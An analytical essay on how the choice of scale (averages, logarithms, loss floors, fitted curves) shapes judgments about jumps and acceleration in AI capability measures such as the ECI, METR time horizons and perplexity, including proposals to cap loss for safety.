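The index also depends on how researchers divide up their tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI's current fit covers 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons. The ECI and the time horizon are therefore no longer entirely separate measurements, so agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than it used to be.

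The researchers tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. With the full set, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. The median in the random subsets was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies had reported results with those on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance.

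These checks make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks determine the average pace. They are little help in detecting a shift shared by most of the new benchmarks, because a random subset would usually contain it too.

### Indices that average scores

The simplest index is an average. SuperGLUE and LiveBench, two of the benchmarks in the original paper, are themselves averages over several tasks. An average needs no fitted curve, but models can be compared fairly only if they all take every test. In an average of ten tests, a gain of 10 percentage points on one test adds 1 point, whether the model went from 50% to 60% or from 89% to 99%.

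Averages also depend on the units of their components. In tests of computer speed, engineers often divided each result by that of a reference machine and took the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that this leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

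The arithmetic mean of relative running times can change which computer looks faster, depending on which one is the reference. Suppose computer X runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 40, while computer Y takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to X, Y's times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the computers look equally fast whichever is the reference.

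Suppose a model scores x on one test and y on another, and we multiply all the scores on the first test by k. The arithmetic mean becomes (kx + y) ÷ 2, which gives the first test k times as much weight. The geometric mean becomes √(kxy), or √k × √(xy), so every model's index is multiplied by the same factor, √k. The geometric mean therefore keeps the size of every jump relative to a straight-line trend, while the arithmetic mean can change it.

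The next table shows how four models, released a year apart, scored on two tests. Test A is scored as a percentage and test B out of 10, though an analyst could also convert the test B scores to percentages.

| Year | Test A (%) | Test B (out of 10) | Arithmetic mean, B out of 10 | Arithmetic mean, B in % | Geometric mean, B out of 10 | Geometric mean, B in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
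| 1 | 30 | 2 | 16 | 25 | 7.7 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 | 21.5 | 35 | 11.0 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 6 | 28 | 55 | 17.3 | 54.8 |
| Discontinuity in years | | | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Converting test B to percentages increases the last model's lead from about ten weeks to a year if we use the arithmetic mean. With the geometric mean, the lead is a year in both columns.

The geometric mean also has weaknesses. Adding a constant to every score on one test, for example by no longer correcting for guessing, raises every arithmetic mean by the same amount and does not change jumps measured against a straight-line trend, but it can change jumps in the geometric mean. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean can also hide a difference that users care about. Someone who runs both programs once waits 50 seconds with computer X and 40 with computer Y, although their geometric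 means are equal.

Choosing the geometric mean means choosing a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the scores. Doubling a score on one test from 1% to 2% therefore raises the index by the same factor as doubling it from 40% to 80%.

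## Should task length and prediction loss be read on a logarithmic scale?

Task length and prediction loss have real units. An hour is the same length in every laboratory, and a loss of zero means that a model predicted every token with certainty. An index like the ECI has neither a fixed unit nor a meaningful zero. But real units determine only how we measure task length and loss, not how much progress a change in either represents. People who agree on the number of minutes can still disagree about whether going from 5 hours to 10 is as big an advance as going from 5 minutes to 10.

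### Where the logarithm comes from

METR fits this curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is a slope, and σ is the logistic curve. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty.

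Suppose β is 0.7. Each doubling of the horizon then adds 0.7 × ln 2, or 0.49, to the log-odds of success on every task, long or short. The formula therefore makes doublings look like the natural unit. But we can write the same formula without any logarithms:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

It predicts the same successes in both forms, so a good fit can't show whether capability rises with the horizon or with its logarithm.

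### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months later, and its horizon was 2.45 times as long, which is about 1.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, an increase of that size would take about nine months, so Opus 4.6 came six and a half months early. If they double every three and a half months, it came two months early.

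If progress is measured in minutes, one update to a commercial model was a bigger advance than everything from the first neural networks to Opus 4.5. It added 426 minutes to the horizon, while all earlier progress had added 293. The best horizon in early 2019 was a few seconds, so the average rate from then to Opus 4.5 was about 43 minutes a year. At that rate, a gain of 426 minutes would take almost ten years.

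Like Opus 4.6, any model that more than doubles the record adds more minutes than all its predecessors combined, and this happens repeatedly on an exponential trend.

The improvement looks more modest when measured by success rate. With β at 0.7, the rate would rise from 75% for Opus 4.5 to 85% for Opus 4.6 on one-hour tasks, from 50% to 65% on 293-minute tasks, and from 19% to 30% on 40-hour tasks.

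The 719 minutes are also uncertain. Even if we treat the figure for Opus 4.5 as exact, the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 means the step could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.8 doublings. The estimate also depends on the assumed curve. If we edit METR's data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This odd result suggests that one logistic curve does not fit short and long tasks equally well.

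METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both show the same jumps. In recent models, that fraction has shrunk. The step to Opus 4.6 added only about 40% as many minutes to the 80% horizon as all earlier progress had. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster recent trend, pointed out that Opus 4.6 lies close to the existing line on a chart of 80% horizons, and some suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

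### The case for doublings

The times people take on a task usually follow a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Psychologists find this pattern in reaction times and in untimed tests. A simple explanation is that skill and difficulty multiply the time instead of adding to it:

ln(time) = difficulty − skill + luck

On this account, a person with one more unit of skill than another takes about 37% as long to finish every task. METR's own engineers were roughly ten times faster than its hired test-takers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. The length of a "two-hour task" therefore depends on who was timed on it.

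If a different group of people were twice as fast on every task, all horizons would halve, and the jumps would keep the same relative sizes in both hours and doublings. But experts may have a bigger advantage on long tasks. Suppose they need an hour for a one-hour task but only 25 hours for a 100-hour task, so that a task of t hours takes them t^0.7 hours. Timed against these experts, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 3.0 hours and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 5.7 hours. The gain of 2.7 hours is now smaller than all earlier progress combined.

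On a logarithmic scale, switching to the experts multiplies every step by 0.7, so each jump still equals the same number of years of progress. An analyst who counts doublings therefore doesn't need to decide which people set the standard, at least as long as their times are related by a power law.

Counting in doublings also better matches how people talk about human ability. A mathematician may solve in an hour a problem that would take a bright school-leaver several years of study, but few people would call the mathematician ten thousand times better at mathematics. This is weak evidence, because our impressions of ability could be logarithmic, as our perception of loudness roughly is.

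### The case for hours

At $50 an hour, a five-hour task costs an employer $250 and a twelve-hour task $600, so a model replaces more than twice as much paid work each time it completes the longer task. Someone who cares about economic effects may reasonably want a linear scale, on which twelve hours is more than twice as much as five.

The argument works for a single task, but the value of a longer horizon to a whole company depends on how the company's spending is spread across tasks of different lengths. If it spends $1 million a year on tasks that take one to two hours, another million on tasks of two to three hours, and so on, each extra hour of horizon brings another $1 million of work within reach. If it instead spends $1 million each on tasks of one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours, it takes a doubling of the horizon to add $1 million of work, so equal steps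 on a logarithmic scale represent equal amounts of money.

A company might also care about how often someone has to step in. Assuming no failures, a 1,000-hour project split into pieces as long as the model's horizon takes 205 pieces with Opus 4.5 and 83 with Opus 4.6, which means 122 fewer handovers. Going from a one-hour horizon to that of Opus 4.5 had already eliminated 795. By this measure, progress slows even while the horizon doubles on schedule.

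The tasks also differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long tasks demand much more specialised knowledge, such as programming for machine learning. A model that passes longer tasks may have become better at sustained work, or may just know more. Simple data entry that takes a person ten hours would be far easier for a model than a research problem that takes a person the same time.

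Doublings seem to me the better unit for measuring ability, while hours make sense for measuring the money or time saved in particular uses.

### Horizons that outgrow an exponential

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, so that even a logarithmic chart curves upward. One reason is that, according to *METR Time Horizons*, models with six-month horizons could perhaps double the speed of research inside AI companies, which would then shorten the time to the next doubling of the horizon. Another is that the horizon is defined as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model that succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If some finite level of ability is enough for that, the horizon must go to infinity as models approach that level.

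Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endlessly many doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

A 12-hour horizon would grow to about six working years after 26 months, and would be infinite after 40.

But the assumption produces this date almost by itself. The sum doesn't include the current horizon, so a model that could manage only 15-second tasks today would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. The data also don't yet require doubling times that keep shrinking. The doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for models released in 2024 and 2025, but the figure reported in November 2026 was still 3.6 months. A single change from one exponential to a faster one fits those numbers. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or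 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly.

### Five index points to a doubling

Counting doublings of task length is nearly the same as measuring progress on the ECI. A rough rule from the index's launch equates one doubling with 5 ECI points, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be worth about 6.5 points.

The match is closer still for Anthropic's own models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a straight line between the AECI and the logarithm of the 50% horizon, and the line explained more than 99% of the variation. The fit predicted a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not properly check such figures at the time, because the longest task in its set took 30 hours. For these models, judging a jump against a straight-line trend in AECI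 therefore gives almost the same result as judging it against an exponential trend in hours.

The link is looser across all companies. Epoch AI found that the record on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, horizons should then double every 4.3 months, somewhat slower than METR's data show. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also estimates the 2024 acceleration at 90% on the index but only 40% for time horizons, and dates the two accelerations six months apart. If the index were an exact linear rescaling of log horizons for the same models, the two percentages would be equal.

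Agreement between the two measures makes it less likely that a fluke in one produced the trend. It can't show that equal gains in ability produce equal changes in either measure, because both could exaggerate gains over the same range of ability.

### Loss and perplexity can disagree

Prediction loss seems less affected by such choices, because it doesn't depend on anyone's selection of tasks. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is then 0.77, and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2.

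Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, but perplexity gives more weight to progress at high losses. Suppose four models, released a year apart, have losses of 4, 3, 2 and 0.5. Loss fell by 1 a year and then by 1.5, so the last model is half a year ahead of the earlier trend. The models' perplexities are 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6. Perplexity fell by an average of 23.6 a year and then by only 5.7, so on this scale the last model is nine months behind the trend.

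Neither scale converts prediction loss into accuracy. One model might give every correct token a probability of 60%, while another gives nine out of ten correct tokens 99% but the tenth only 30%, ranking a wrong token above it. The first model always ranks the correct token highest and has a perplexity of 1.67. The second is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its perplexity is lower, at 1.14. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that choosing the model with the lower perplexity will not always select the more accurate one.

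### A logarithmic plot needs a floor

Researchers often plot loss on a logarithmic axis because of a regularity known as a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ C^a

L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and a are positive constants. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable; for example, nobody can be sure which word follows "Her favourite colour is".

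Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln A − a × ln C

This is a straight line, so equal steps in ln(L − E) correspond to multiplying computing power by the same factor. That is a good reason to use a logarithmic scale, but only for L − E, the loss above the floor. Plotting ln L means assuming that the floor is zero, and as with any exponential trend, moving the zero can create or remove a jump.

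Suppose the losses in four successive years are 1.00, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. With a floor of 0.60, the loss above the floor halves every year, so the last model is on the trend set by the first three. With a floor of 0.50, it is about four months behind that trend. With a floor of 0.64, it is a year ahead, because it removes five-sixths of the loss that was still above the floor.

The same thing happens with OpenAI's figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company's loss on its test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The table compares the two improvements on five scales, using illustrative floors.

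| Scale | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Loss | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Log of loss, floor of 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| Log of loss above 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 2.6 |
| Log of loss above 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 3.2 |

Loss and perplexity differ little here because the whole range is narrow. The choice of floor matters more, especially when models get close to it.

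Researchers can estimate a floor by training models of several sizes with the same method and fitting the scaling law. They can't do this from OpenAI's published chart, which plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against computing power, but even that version would mix several training methods. A better method can change A and a, so a curve through successive products might not follow a single scaling law.

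### Two companies publish their curves

OpenAI released these figures in November 2026 as part of a safety proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

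Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss on OpenAI's curve barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. It fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Part of that shape may come from the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of unseen computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total penalty on a text of 1,000 tokens is 910, which is a loss of 0.91 per token. If a new method splits the same text into 950 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.96. Without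 a correction for this, the flat part of the curve would understate progress.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, companies could manipulate it, and a cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe. Anthropic's curve also falls over time, but each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

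*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of the losses with scores on the AECI. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is lower than o3's, but it scores only 137.

No change of scale can reconcile these results. Any order-preserving rescaling of loss keeps GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 on the AECI. Loss measures a model after it has learned to predict text, whereas the AECI measures it after further training has taught it to solve problems. A chart of loss can therefore be flat in years when a chart of the AECI climbs quickly, even if both use sensible scales.

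### What a cap on perplexity would slow down

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The estimate uses 19 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its underlying text predictor. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

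For two models with the same loss, the formula gives the later one 6.9 extra ECI points for each year between them. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight scores rose over the same period, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts whether it would, especially as companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training.

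Ivanov measured loss on code, ordinary web text and other material, and corrected for differences in tokens. The choice of text hardly changed the result, which suggests that Ord's objection about code may not matter much.

The cap halves the rate of progress only if progress is measured on the ECI or a linear rescaling of it. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, it grows 6.3-fold each year without the cap (13.3 points a year) and 2.6-fold with it (6.9 points a year). After two years, a 10-hour horizon would reach about 400 hours without the cap and about 68 hours with it. Measured in hours, the capped models gain only 15% as much as the uncapped ones, so the cap looks far more effective than it does on the ECI.

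### Limits on levels and limits on steps

The effect of a limit on a measure's level doesn't depend on the scale used. A rule against training any model to a loss below 0.70 stops the same models as a rule against a perplexity below 2.01. The choice of which quantity to limit does matter. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

By contrast, whether a model meets a limit on the size of each step can depend on the scale. If a regulator let each new model add at most two doublings to the time horizon, Opus 4.6 would pass. If the limit were five hours, it would fail because it added seven. A model that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours would fail the first limit and pass the second, because it would add 3.3 doublings but only 4.5 hours.

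Steps in loss raise the same problem. Suppose companies agree to lower their models' loss by no more than 0.05 before each safety review, and the floor is 0.65. Going from 0.90 to 0.85 removes a fifth of the loss above the floor, while going from 0.75 to 0.70 removes half. To keep the later step to a fifth, the companies would have to stop at 0.73, which they can't work out without knowing the floor.

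Pachocki's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by attaching a milestone to each limit. Companies could agree on the levels in advance and would then only need to know whether a model had reached the next one. Someone would still have to decide how far apart to put the levels, which requires judging how much danger a given fall in loss adds. Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by about 0.002.

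## Can the past trend show which scale to use?

Arguments about what a scale means often go unresolved, so an analyst might prefer to choose a scale using past data. They would find one on which past progress followed a straight line, then compare new models with that line.

People already do this whenever they fit a curve. An exponential trend in a score y is a straight line in ln y, and the same trick works for any other rising curve. If the trend is y = F(a + b × t), where t is time and F is an increasing function, then undoing F gives

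F⁻¹(y) = a + b × t

Choosing a curve to extend through the scores is equivalent to choosing a scale. One analyst might extend the curve F, and another might convert the scores to the scale F⁻¹ and extend a straight line. If they use the same a and b, they will expect each score on the same date, so they will agree on the size of every jump.

### Four hundred years early, or eleven

To limit the choice of curves, AI Impacts researchers expected each trend to be a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they generally didn't search for curves that fit better. They reconsidered the trend at each new data point. One surprising record did not make them expect faster progress, but after two in a row they started a new, steeper trend.

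The rule matters a great deal for ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, measured by tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity. It treats the trend as a straight line until 1804 and as an exponential afterwards. Against that trend, eleven ships came at least ten years early. HMS Warrior of 1860, one of the first warships with an iron hull and armour plating, was the furthest ahead, at 77 years.

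Nearly all of this disappears if the trend is a hyperbola:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Cubing both sides and inverting them gives 1 ÷ tonnage³ = c × year + d, so the trend is a straight line on the scale 1 ÷ tonnage³. The historical records lie roughly on such a line. Measured against it, no warship came ten or more years early, and even Warrior's lead shrinks to nine years. The lead of the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship launched in 1858, shrinks from 416 years to 11. When AI Impacts measures ships by displacement (their weight) instead of tonnage, that lead shrinks from 407 years to 13.

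On the hyperbola, no ship launched in 1858 can be a large jump, whatever its size. The trend line for 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls to zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. Every finite ship is therefore due before 1869, and one launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years early. Doubling the record divides 1 ÷ tonnage³ by eight, which takes seven-eighths of the time remaining until 1869. If the old record is on trend, a ship twice its size is up to 9.6 years early, one five times its size up to 10.9 years, and one a hundred times its size still less than 11.

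The scale behind this curve is also strange. The largest warship of 1859 measured 4,116 tons. On the hyperbola's scale, growing from 4,116 tons to infinity is about as much progress as growing from 1,883 tons, the record in 1701, to 1,947 tons.

Later ships were evidence against the hyperbola, since nobody built one longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. AI Impacts does not know why ship sizes would have followed a hyperbola, and considers exponentials much more common in technology. But the exponential also fit badly, because ships were repeatedly decades ahead of it.

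### Choosing the curve before the result

Any rising series forms a straight line on some scale, so an analyst can always find a curve that passes through an apparent jump. A good fit means little if the analyst chose the curve after seeing the jump.

The usual approach is to fit a curve to the earlier data alone, then test it on later data. A curve with too many adjustable parameters tends to fail this test because it fits the noise in the old scores, which distorts its forecasts. Trying dozens of curves and reporting only the one that forecast best is a subtler form of cheating, so analysts should also choose the list of curves and the measure of error in advance.

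Even a fair test against past scores can't show how far apart the scores above the old record should be, because no earlier model reached them. Suppose the record has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 130. A year later, a new model scores 140, exactly on trend. Now take a second scale that matches the first up to 130 but counts every point above that as two. The earlier scores are the same on both scales, but on the second the new model scores 150, a year ahead of the trend. Most people would prefer the first scale because its rule is simpler, which is a sensible reason but not one that comes from the past scores.

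### Comparing errors made on different scales

Scales are hard to compare by their forecast errors because the errors are in different units. A typical error of 60 minutes is the same as an error of one hour, though the first number is 60 times as large. An error of 0.4 in the logarithm of the time can't be compared with either.

Converting all the forecasts to one scale doesn't fully solve this, because the choice of scale can determine which forecaster looks more accurate. Suppose two models turn out to have time horizons of one hour and ten hours. One forecaster predicted two hours and nine hours, and another predicted 1.1 hours and seven hours. The first did better measured in hours, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.0 against 2.1, but the second did better measured in doublings, with an error of 0.38 against 0.72.

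The statisticians George Box and David Cox published a remedy in 1964. A forecast with a margin of error spreads probability over the possible scores. If a rescaling f stretches a small interval around the score y by a factor of f′(y), the same probability covers a wider stretch, so the density of probability falls by that factor. To compare two scales fairly, we have to multiply it back:

density for y = density for f(y) × f′(y)

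If the errors follow a bell curve, multiplying these densities over all the data points leads to a simple correction:

corrected error = typical error on the new scale ÷ geometric mean of f′(y)

When we convert hours to minutes, f′(y) is 60 for every score, so dividing the typical error in minutes by 60 makes it equal to the typical error in hours, as it should. When we take natural logarithms, f′(y) is 1 ÷ y, so we multiply the typical error by the geometric mean of the scores.

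The correction can change which scale fits best. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 10, 21, 29 and 40. Their typical distance from the best straight line is 0.67 points on the ordinary scale and 0.115 on a log scale, so the log scale appears to fit much better. The correction multiplies the log-scale error by the geometric mean of the scores, 22.2. That makes it 2.6 points, so the ordinary scale actually fits almost four times as well.

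Box and Cox applied this to a family of scales, (y^λ − 1) ÷ λ, or ln y when λ = 0. A straight-line trend corresponds to λ = 1, an exponential to λ = 0 and the ships' hyperbola to λ = −3. An analyst can estimate λ from the data. The method assumes that, on the right scale, scores scatter equally widely all along the trend, and a dozen record-breaking models will rarely be enough to distinguish similar values of λ.

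The other remedy is to measure the error in the predicted date instead of the error in the score. A trend on any scale implies when the record should reach a given score, and we can measure the error in that date in months on every scale. For example, the METR estimates listed by Epoch AI give GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024. A straight line through those two points reaches GPT-5's 137 minutes in the autumn of 2035, and an exponential reaches it in July 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the straight line was wrong by ten years and the exponential by eleven months.

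Dates have weaknesses too. A company may hold back a finished model for months, which shifts the release date without changing the model. A test based on dates must also count late arrivals, not just early ones. The ships' hyperbola predicted every size of ship before 1870, so a ship in the 1860s could hardly be more than a few years early. Counting only early arrivals would make the hyperbola look accurate, even though it was wrong by about thirty years.

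### The speed-up of 2024

Both of those forecasts for GPT-5 were too late, and many people think AI progress sped up in 2024. To test for a speed-up on the ECI, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for it.

The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. At the old pace, the record would have reached GPT-5's 150 points around the end of 2026, more than a year later than it did. These estimates are fairly imprecise. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

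A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a line without one. Epoch AI therefore used two statistics that penalise extra parameters, and they favoured the bend by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. But Epoch AI compared the bend only with a single straight line, and progress that quickened gradually could have produced the same result.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested more curves on more measures and judged them by their forecasts. It used four measures of capability:

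- the ECI, with one older model, GPT-3.5, added to extend the record back to March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics, built from several benchmarks with a logistic curve like the ECI's
- a similar index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists the curves roughly in order of how fast they eventually grow, with the scale on which each would be a straight line.

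| Curve | Formula | Straight line in |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | y |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | a + bt for each group | y, within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b changing once | y, with a different spacing past the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic boost | a + t(b + c ln t) | no simple formula |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | square root of y, after moving the zero |
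| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | (y − a)^(1/p) |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | ln(y − a) |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | 1 ÷ (y − a) |

In the last three rows, the data also determine a, so the fit chooses where to put the zero of the scale.

The researchers tested the curves by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time. For the ECI, they started in June 2024, fitted each curve to the models released by then, and compared its forecasts with the scores of later models. They then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test until the data ran out. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months, but they also recorded errors over shorter and longer periods. All eight curves predicted the same scores in the same units, so comparing their errors required no Box–Cox correction. The ECI and the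 time horizon have different units, so their errors can't be compared with each other.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways. They used record-breaking models, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily score that rose smoothly between records. The main conclusions were the same each time.

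The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The researchers had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, so the speed-up there means that it grew faster than exponentially.

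Other upward-bending curves did almost as well on each measure. The researchers checked this by leaving out one model, or a tenth of the days, at a time and seeing whether the best curve changed. They concluded that the data were not enough to determine a precise growth rate. The best curve also relies partly on hindsight, because nobody in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, the first of which came out that September.

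On WeirdML, a single line forecast best. Models taking this test get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up. The three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

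Reasoning models may have caused the bend even though it falls in April 2024, before the first of them appeared. The method used to fit the lines probably explains part of that gap. In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in February 2024. A method that forces two lines to meet will therefore tend to place the bend months before the new models arrived.

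The update also forecasts that, if the 14-point pace continues, a model that sets a record on 1 January 2027 will have a 90% probability of scoring between 166 and 176.

### Did the scales bend instead?

All of these tests compare curves on a scale chosen in advance. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the scales themselves may have caused the bend. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other multi-step work, on which reasoning models should do especially well.

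Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones in the ECI, meaning that scores on them rise more steeply with capability. Steeper benchmarks don't distort the index if the fit estimates their slopes correctly, but the fit includes a penalty that pulls all the slopes towards zero. Without that penalty, Lewis found that the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the earlier ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates each gain on the new benchmarks by about a third. Correcting an error of that size would cut Epoch AI's slope ratio from 1.85 to about 1.4, so the error could explain some of the speed-up but not all of it.

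A change in what the benchmarks measure could create a larger apparent acceleration. Suppose models gain 15 points a year in reasoning and 5 in everything else, at constant rates. If reasoning makes up a fifth of the index at first, the index rises by 7 points a year. If reasoning later makes up four-fifths, the index rises by 13. The slope ratio is then 1.86, although no skill is improving faster. This requires a drastic change in the mix, and one could reply that harder intellectual work really does need more reasoning.

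Lewis gives a similar explanation for the time horizon. METR's task set combines very short software tasks, which make up about the easiest quarter, with longer ones. A long task requires many steps to go right, so a small improvement on each step greatly improves the chance of finishing. Steady progress would then look slow while models mastered the short tasks and fast once they moved on to the long ones. The share of tasks that models completed did begin to rise faster after it passed about 25%. METR's curve also predicts too many successes on the short tasks, and the trend is steeper when METR leaves those tasks out.

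If this is right, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 because both began using tests with many steps at about the same time. Lewis also sees some support for this in the other two measures. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, and it shows no speed-up. The mathematics index has a bend that looks smaller than the ECI's, and it contains only one benchmark from before 2024, which is 30–40% less discriminating than the rest.

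Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if benchmarks had become steeper and the index had handled this correctly. The pattern could also arise because most of the scores come from recent models. These models get nearly everything right on the old, easy benchmarks, and a benchmark near its ceiling seems to distinguish between models less well than it really does.

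### A bend at a score or at a date

The two explanations make different predictions about models that lag behind the record. If part of the scale is stretched, every group of models should seem to improve faster when it reaches that part, whether in 2024 or 2026. If a new training method caused the speed-up, models should improve faster when their developers adopt the method, whatever the models' scores at the time.

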